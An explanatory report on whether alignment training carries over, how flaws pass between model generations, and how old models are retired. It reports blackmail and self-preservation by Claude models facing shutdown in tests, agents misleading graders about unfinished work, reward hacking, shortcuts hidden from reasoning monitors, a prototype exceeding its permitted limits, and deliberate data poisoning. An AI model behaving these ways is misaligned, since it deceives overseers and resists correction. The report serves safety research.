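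O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits both sets of results. It distinguishes a model's knowledge from its propensities, which are its tendencies to act in certain ways. A laboratory technique is precise, so a model that has never read about it will struggle to reconstruct it. Insulting someone or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can do either without having seen examples. It may even need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

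It also fits older work. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the bad text in the training data. They scored the data with a reward model and trained the language model to predict text given its score, so they could later ask for high-scoring text. This method, called conditional training, cut undesirable output such as offensive comments by up to a factor of ten and preserved the model's performance on other tasks. It satisfied people's preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by correction.

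Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that conditional training beat four alternatives on almost every test. Deleting the low-scoring text did better only on a programming test. Scoring all the text adds little work compared with pretraining. Conditional training reduced undesirable output but did not eliminate it, and the results concern the quality of a model's writing, not whether an AI agent deceives its user.

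### Stories about well-behaved AI

Web text, including novels and safety research, contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model asked to play an AI assistant might imitate them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added documents in which an AI faces a temptation, either gives in or resists, and gives its reasons. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers and film plots. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

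The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios that the added documents resemble | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
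| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% could partly reflect teaching to the test, because the team had generated about 2,800 documents showing good behavior for each of those scenarios. The last column is a better check, since no documents matched its scenarios, and the fall there was proportionally just as large. But those scenarios are still similar to the others, because the same AI model wrote them all from texts on AI safety, and they all offer two ready-made choices.

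Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, which again suggests that aims are not a matter of missing information. Part of the effect survived post-training. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same supervised fine-tuning, on more than two million conversations, and then direct preference optimization. When a system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with the good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

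A developer doesn't have to start from scratch to use the method. When Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. The average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, the model trained on the documents throughout scored 55% instead of 66%. Chance may explain some of the loss, because each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours and the researchers could do only one per model.

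The effect did not survive other kinds of further training. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues found that their documents did not protect a model from this.

Korbak, by then at OpenAI, led a test of the same documents on a larger and more modern model, reported in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The test used three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. After pretraining, the team trained one version on 230,000 of the documents that show good behavior, another on as many that show misbehavior, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

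On scenarios like those of Tice and colleagues, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. On more realistic conversations, the stories of good and bad AI had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the version without stories. Average scores didn't differ significantly on tests of agents, which included impossible programming tasks that can induce a model to cheat. OpenAI suggests that exposure to text about misbehaviour of any kind may help a model learn from later training what to avoid, but has no firm explanation.

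The negative result has its own limits. OpenAI left out all safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and it used about 340 million tokens of them, a sixteenth of what Tice and colleagues used in their full version. More documents, or better ones, might have had a larger effect. Still, the result shows that a model can improve greatly on two-choice questions without improving in its work as an agent.

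### Teaching reasons

Anthropic worked on a more specific failure, seen in fictional tests of its Claude 4 models. In these tests, the AI reads a company's emails and learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traces this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. In an unfamiliar role, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

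The researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The effect was small. They then produced transcripts in which the AI also explained its values and why it would not take the bad option. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour over three kinds of test: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

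| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, AI also explains why | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios and used only 1/28 as much text, even though giving advice in a chat is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer in the data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

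Training on advice also carried over better to situations outside the three tests. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, training on cases like the test lowers the score that was supposed to reveal a problem, and may not fix the problem itself.

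Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of admirable AIs, much as Tice and colleagues had. With a large, well-made set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories didn't mention blackmail, and many were about ordinary situations, such as a difficult conversation with a user.

The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result, but the two tests were quite different. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it had the same aim as the documents. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in mathematics and programming, regardless of behaviour. Anthropic's documents also described a particular character, which later training could reinforce, whereas OpenAI used stories about many unrelated AIs. Anthropic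 has applied its methods to every production model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements. This is evidence from full-scale training, but many other things changed between those models.

The same production use suggests that any loss of ability is acceptable, and three million tokens are a tiny amount next to the trillions used in pretraining. But the method doesn't rule out any kind of misbehavior. A model that misbehaves in 1% of such dilemmas has a 63% chance of misbehaving at least once in 100 independent ones. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of zero on their tests is no guarantee. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. OpenAI's prototype picked up some of the habits behind the attack on Hugging Face from such tasks.

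### How well does alignment training carry over?

Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was more pessimistic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update cites real cases in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

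These incidents show that current training leaves serious misbehaviour in place, but they are weaker evidence about the cause. A model may fail to apply a lesson from one setting in another, or a different part of its training may have rewarded the wrong thing. Better examples of good character would help with the first problem, while the second calls for better rewards. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

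Lindsey's view and the results of Kutasov and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct kind of training generalised poorly, and they needed many attempts to find data that did better. They could tell which data did better because they had tests that were very different from the training. A developer can't compare data this way for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to test.

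Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, show how much AI agents can do when good tests exist. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one processor, and tried again. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the model's abilities. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to expose misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, did less well.

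This is some of the best evidence that alignment training can carry over, and it makes such training much cheaper to develop. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, and Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI's documents lost most of their effect at about that stage.

A benchmark can also make a model look better than it is. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose reports sometimes convinced an AI reviewer that they had finished work they hadn't done, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. If agents can fool a grader this way, training on its scores may teach a model to write more convincing reports. Reading a model's reasoning is one way to catch this, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2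 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

### From test results to effectiveness

In the earlier formula for the share of risk removed, e is the effectiveness of a safety measure on a new component. With the other inputs unchanged, e has to be at least 0.74 for a new-first strategy to remove half of all risk within two years. The fall from 34% to 9% that Tice and colleagues found after post-training corresponds to 0.74, almost exactly the minimum. The fall from 22% to about 1% in the advice data of Kutasov and colleagues would give 0.95. OpenAI's tests of agents would give roughly zero for the same kind of documents that Tice and colleagues used.

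Values of e range from zero to 0.95, so a developer can't estimate e from a single test. The higher values apply to failures that researchers had already identified and could measure. A method that prevents nine minor failures may also do nothing about a tenth, serious one. For a new kind of failure, a cautious developer would assume a value well below 0.74 until tests unlike the training data supported a higher one.

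With filtering, e depends mostly on who is using the model. It could be close to one against someone who only asks the model about a dangerous technique. It would be much lower against someone who already has the relevant papers and wants help understanding them, and lower still against someone who can train the model on them.

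## Do new models inherit flaws from old pipelines?

A model with entirely new weights can still pick up faults from the data, rewards and code that produced its predecessors. The best-documented case is a harmless habit that persisted through several generations of OpenAI's models. There is less evidence that harmful behaviour is passed on in the same way, and much of it comes from experiments on small models.

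### How a flaw reaches a new model

Developers often reuse reward signals and graders. If a grader has an odd preference, it pushes every model it scores in the same direction.

New models can also inherit flaws from older models' outputs. A developer may have an older model write example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and the new model learns to imitate them, including habits that nobody noticed. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", often to get a smaller and cheaper model with similar abilities, and the student may pick up the teacher's flaws as well as its abilities.

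Models built on the same base can share its leanings, and so can the reward models that grade them, because reward models usually start out as language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open-weight reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models. As one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

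Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. A preference for freedom over love isn't a safety flaw, but a developer that builds its reward model on an old base may keep more of the old grader's preferences than it expects, even if it collects new human rankings.

The public web is the least certain route. People post chatbots' answers and write about what AI systems have done, and developers collect those pages for later pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that stories about AI changed a model's choices in short scenarios, but OpenAI found no significant effect in its tests of agents.

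Flaws that enter early in training may matter most. Researchers at Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. These versions scored much like the finished models on tests of ethical dilemmas, unsafe answers and cheating. Old web text and model-written examples usually enter during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

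### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

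Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and OpenAI found that they clustered in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

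The prompt explained only part of this, so OpenAI examined the training. It used Codex, its programming agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out immediately. It gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model produces more of them. Some of its outputs are then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to mention goblins. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5,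 it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often as a result. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had a Nerdy personality.

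OpenAI then had to add an instruction to Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and barred GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI was retrofitting a new model to suppress a habit that began in the training of older ones.

### From goblins to harmful habits

The word "goblin" is useful for studying inheritance because it is rare and easy to count, and nobody meant to teach it. Rewards can reinforce harmful habits in the same way. The OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face had learned to exceed its permitted limits partly because some training tasks rewarded it for doing so.

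Harmful habits may spread less easily than the goblin habit did, though. Developers check training data for offensive text and train models to refuse dangerous requests, while nothing in the training worked against goblins until OpenAI noticed them. But a harmful habit may also be much harder to spot, and so may go unnoticed for longer. Anyone can search for "goblin", but no single word reveals that a model exaggerates how much work it has finished.

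It is also unclear how much of the habit GPT-5.5 got from older models' outputs. OpenAI found goblins in the fine-tuning data but doesn't report training a version without those examples. The reward may have contributed directly, since OpenAI had not yet traced the problem to it when GPT-5.5's training began.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that several open models trained with reinforcement learning consistently learned to cheat on their tasks. The cheating led to egregious misbehaviour on some unrelated tests but not on others. Misconduct can therefore spread within one model beyond the tasks where it was rewarded, though less evenly than the goblins did.

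### Traits hidden in unrelated data

OpenAI could filter out mentions of goblins because they were visible in the text. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated part of the work.

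In their basic experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it in a system prompt that it loves owls. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers and discarded any output that contained something else. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists and asked for its favourite animal. A control student got the same training on lists from a model without the trait. Any fine-tuning might shift a model's answers, so the comparison with the control shows how much of the shift is due to the teacher's trait. They also tested computer code and written reasoning as the data, and misalignment as the trait.

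Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the main result with animals and found stronger effects with politicians. When the teacher's system prompt favoured Donald Trump, a student based on the open-weight model Qwen named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The training also unintentionally made Qwen less likely to refuse to name a favourite politician. A simple classifier could barely tell the teacher's number lists from the control lists, scoring 0.53 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

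The effect was uneven. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Traits transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

A shared base matters because of how training adjusts weights. Cloud and colleagues prove that one small enough training step on any output from the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, explain. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, measured at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jδ. A student that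 takes a small step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

This is a square, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction as long as their outputs differ, whatever the data is about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the argument no longer applies. The proof also covers only one small step, and moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't guarantee that the student will show the trait.

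In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found further limits. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving its weights alone and training a small set of additions to them. In their tests, training all the weights passed on no traits, and LoRA passed them on only at some sizes of addition. The effect also usually disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. In one case, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the matching prompt and 12.9% with no prompt. However, Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public.

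A developer that tests a student model only for its teacher's exact trait could wrongly conclude that the student inherited nothing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that when a teacher prefers one colour, its student may come to prefer a related one. Nief and colleagues saw students choose the wolverine when their teachers loved wolves.

These limits are fairly reassuring about accidental inheritance. GPT-6 Astra, for example, isn't a fine-tune of an earlier model, so the proof gives no reason to expect it to pick up hidden traits from GPT-5.6's output. It could still pick up visible habits by imitating that output. The risk of passing on hidden traits is higher when a developer fine-tunes several products from one base model and trains them on each other's output.

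An attacker may be able to get around these limits. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning to plant behaviour on purpose. Their attack worked regardless of which model wrote the data and which one learned from it. It also survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every example.

### When training grades the reasoning

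Some pipeline faults make other flaws harder to find. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training penalises this reasoning, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it there. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported this effect, and the company has a policy against grading the reasoning.

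Google discovered the effect of such a penalty by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

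If the signs of cheating are proportional to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 by the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

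The model's silence came from a fault in the pipeline, not from an older model. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. But faults of this kind can last for several model generations if nobody finds them. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the chain of thought (CoT) in some training runs for models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 was not affected.

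Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic judges that its errors posed no significant safety risk at that level of ability, but that more capable models will require more careful work.

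It isn't clear that either company's error did much damage. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well people can monitor its models through their reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and its author says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news had raised. The author puts the chance that the affected models learned to leave out worrying thoughts, such as a wish for power, at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's measurements could have missed an effect this narrow. If the models did learn to omit such thoughts, later models trained on their outputs might too.

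### Can developers renew the pipeline?

A developer can repair its pipeline once, and every later model benefits. OpenAI, for example, had to remove the goblin reward only once. Such repairs fit a new-first strategy because they change old data or code for the sake of new models. They would reduce h, the share of a safety measure's gain that inherited flaws cancel.

A developer can quickly replace a faulty reward, but it can't easily find trillions of tokens of fresh text for pretraining. It may also depend on its existing models to write and grade new data. Redwood Research's review raises the concern that flaws in future models will be hard to fix because developers rely substantially on earlier, flawed models to train them.

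Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from. When a developer finds a flaw in one model, they can use these records to identify every later model that learned from its outputs, and to check whether a teacher and student model share a base model. Poolside keeps such records, but public disclosures are much less detailed. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, lists types of post-training data, such as human preferences and tool use.

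Egan and colleagues offer a more specific use for such records. Earlier defences against subliminal learning required a developer to know which trait to look for. Their method needs several datasets on different tasks, all generated by the same teacher model. They fine-tune the same base model separately on each and compare the weight changes. The teacher's trait should change the weights by a similar amount each time, while the skills needed for each task vary.

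Suppose that, over three datasets, the change along the trait's direction is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the change along a skill's direction is 2, 5 and 8. The average change is five times as large for the skill. But the method in effect divides each average by its variance, which gives 150 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill, so the trait stands out.

Egan and colleagues recovered the teachers' favourite animals this way and suppressed those preferences with almost no loss of task performance. The method always returns some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so a researcher has to amplify that direction and see how the model's behaviour changes. The method also fails if the trait helps with the tasks, as a tendency to cheat might. A developer couldn't use it without records of which model wrote which dataset.

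Data filtering works best when a flaw is easy to see in the text, so it can remove much of a model's dangerous knowledge. OpenAI could use it on creature words for the same reason, although the company gives no figures for how well that worked. Filtering does little against subliminal traits, because the number lists that transmit them contain nothing a filter can recognise.

The evidence for auditing rewards is more encouraging. OpenAI's audit traced the goblins to a single reward, and a new automated system revealed that OpenAI had accidentally graded reasoning. Redwood Research suggests two checks that would have taken Anthropic little effort. Engineers could read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward. They could also change only the reasoning in an attempt and test whether the score changes.

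If a fault affects 8% of episodes, the chance that it appears at least once in 100 random samples is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

An earlier, separate error in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 episodes would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. Finding a fault that rare requires the second check, which software can run on a large scale. Redwood Research, an outsider, guesses that noticing the 8% error would have taken a few hours of work, and that a process to catch such errors before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks. Reading samples works only if the reader knows that the reward isn't supposed to see the reasoning.

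In all of these audits, the developers were also looking for something specific. OpenAI searched its rewards for goblins because users and employees had complained about them, and it searched for graded reasoning because it already had a rule against grading it. The audits also came late, after OpenAI and Anthropic had each trained several models with graded reasoning. To keep a fault out of the next model, a developer has to find it before that model's training begins. OpenAI did not do this in time for GPT-5.5, even though the first reports of goblins had come in months earlier.

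## How much risk remains in old models still in use?

A developer that repairs its training pipeline protects its future models, but people may keep using the earlier ones for years. The developer can withdraw an old model that runs on its own servers, though customers may object. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In the best-documented case of a harmful hosted model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, most of the alleged harm seems to date from when the model was new. For open-weight models, the available data can't show how much of the risk comes from old ones.

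### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it helped ChatGPT gain many daily users. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* attributes both the model's popularity and its danger to its tendency to form emotional bonds with people by mirroring and encouraging them. OpenAI had trained updates to the model on users' preferences from millions of comparisons between slightly different answers.

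OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Reports of psychotic episodes among users were already public. But many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o again on February 13. It said that users could now adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

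OpenAI didn't mention safety as a reason in its announcement. But according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

Some customers kept GPT-4o longer. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. ChatGPT's voice mode, which uses a base model similar to GPT-4o's, didn't change. Retiring a model can therefore leave similar models in use.

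### How many people is 0.1%?

Even 0.1% of users can be a lot of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, calculates that share as about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. The Decoder suggests it could be hundreds of thousands.

The figure also understates how many people wanted the model, because only paying subscribers could still choose it. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure doesn't measure how long each person used the model either, and someone who regards a chatbot as a friend may talk to it for hours.

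The people who stayed were probably not typical users. They had to pay and then pick an old model over newer ones, so many must have been strongly attached to it. A Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Campaigners are likely to be more attached than other users, so the share among remaining users may be lower. But the model's critics blame attachment for much of the harm, so the average risk per person may have been higher in this small group than among ChatGPT's users as a whole.

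Withdrawing the model also carried risk for the same people. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and a former family therapist warned that the shutdown could lead to suicides. A clinical psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez compared the loss for some users to losing a friend. Any estimate of a retirement's net benefit should subtract the harm it causes from the harm it prevents, but no one seems to have measured either.

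### When did the harm happen?

The number of lawsuits over ChatGPT has grown quickly. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported seven new lawsuits involving four suicides, in which the plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings. In early 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 cases involving suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. By December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

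These are allegations, and not all of them concern GPT-4o. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed in October 2026 about flattery by some OpenAI models, the collection of children's data, and the attack on Hugging Face. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for more than a year, so it would appear in many such cases even if it were no worse than other models.

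The dates in individual cases are more informative. Fortune reports that Adam Raine, 16, began the conversations at issue in September 2024 and died in April 2025. Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose in May 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly advised him on combining drugs, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Both died while GPT-4o was still a current model, before OpenAI first withdrew it.

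The plaintiffs also describe faults that GPT-4o had from the start. According to PPC Land, the complaint in Nelson's case contrasts ChatGPT's earlier refusals to discuss recreational drugs with its behaviour after GPT-4o's launch, when it was instructed not to seem judgmental. Lawyers in several of the cases claim in Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026) that OpenAI knew from the beginning that the model was particularly dangerous. If they are right, better safety work before May 2024, as a new-first strategy calls for, could have prevented much of the harm.

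In a later case, Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents claim that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. Most use of ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5.2 by then, so the date alone doesn't suggest that she was using an old model. More cases from GPT-4o's last months could still emerge, since Nelson's parents sued a year after his death.

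Even so, the second period would have to be far more dangerous per user to cause more harm than the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that the total number of users stayed constant, and that half of ChatGPT's users relied on GPT-4o during the 15 months when it was current and 1% during the six months after its return. GPT-4o would then have had 125 times as much use in the first period. If the people who stayed were 20 times as likely to come to harm in any month, the second period would still account for only about 14% of the total harm.

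### How long do hosted models last?

OpenAI's models usually stay available longer through its programming interface (API), which companies use to build their own products, than in ChatGPT. The version of GPT-4o tuned for chat was due to leave the API on February 16, 2026, three days after the model left ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat. Other versions stayed in the API, and OpenAI lists a shutdown date of January 14, 2027, for the last two, 11 months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

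The 0.1% figure doesn't include this use. Software built on the API also lacks ChatGPT's protections, such as its attempt to predict which users are under 18, unless the developer adds something similar. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who were about to lose GPT-4o and were building their own replacements with the API.

The table shows how long five models remain available in the API, based on dates from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software products lose support.

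| Model | Released | Shutdown | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | October 2026 | 44 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |

The lifetimes seem to be falling fast, partly because the table includes models from late 2025 only if OpenAI has already set a shutdown date for them. GPT-5.2 came out a month after GPT-5.1 and has no such date, so it may last much longer.

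OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both got three months, which suggests that the short notice had little to do with GPT-4o's own record.

Some other components outlast the chat models. OpenAI still offers omni-moderation, a harmful-content filter released in September 2024, and text-embedding-ada-002, a 2022 model that turns text into numbers for uses such as search. Neither has a shutdown date, so an application can switch to the newest language model and still depend on a filter that is more than two years old.

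### Reasons to retire models slowly

GPT-4o makes a case for retiring a harmful model quickly. Anthropic has set out the case for caution. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* listed four downsides of retiring models:

- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
- Researchers lose the chance to study it and compare it with later models.
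- Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative concern.

In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced shutdown and replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes used harmful ones when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic hopes to reduce this risk by training models to respond better and by making real retirements less troubling to them.

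Anthropic has committed to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expresses, but it has not promised to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published guidance for those users.

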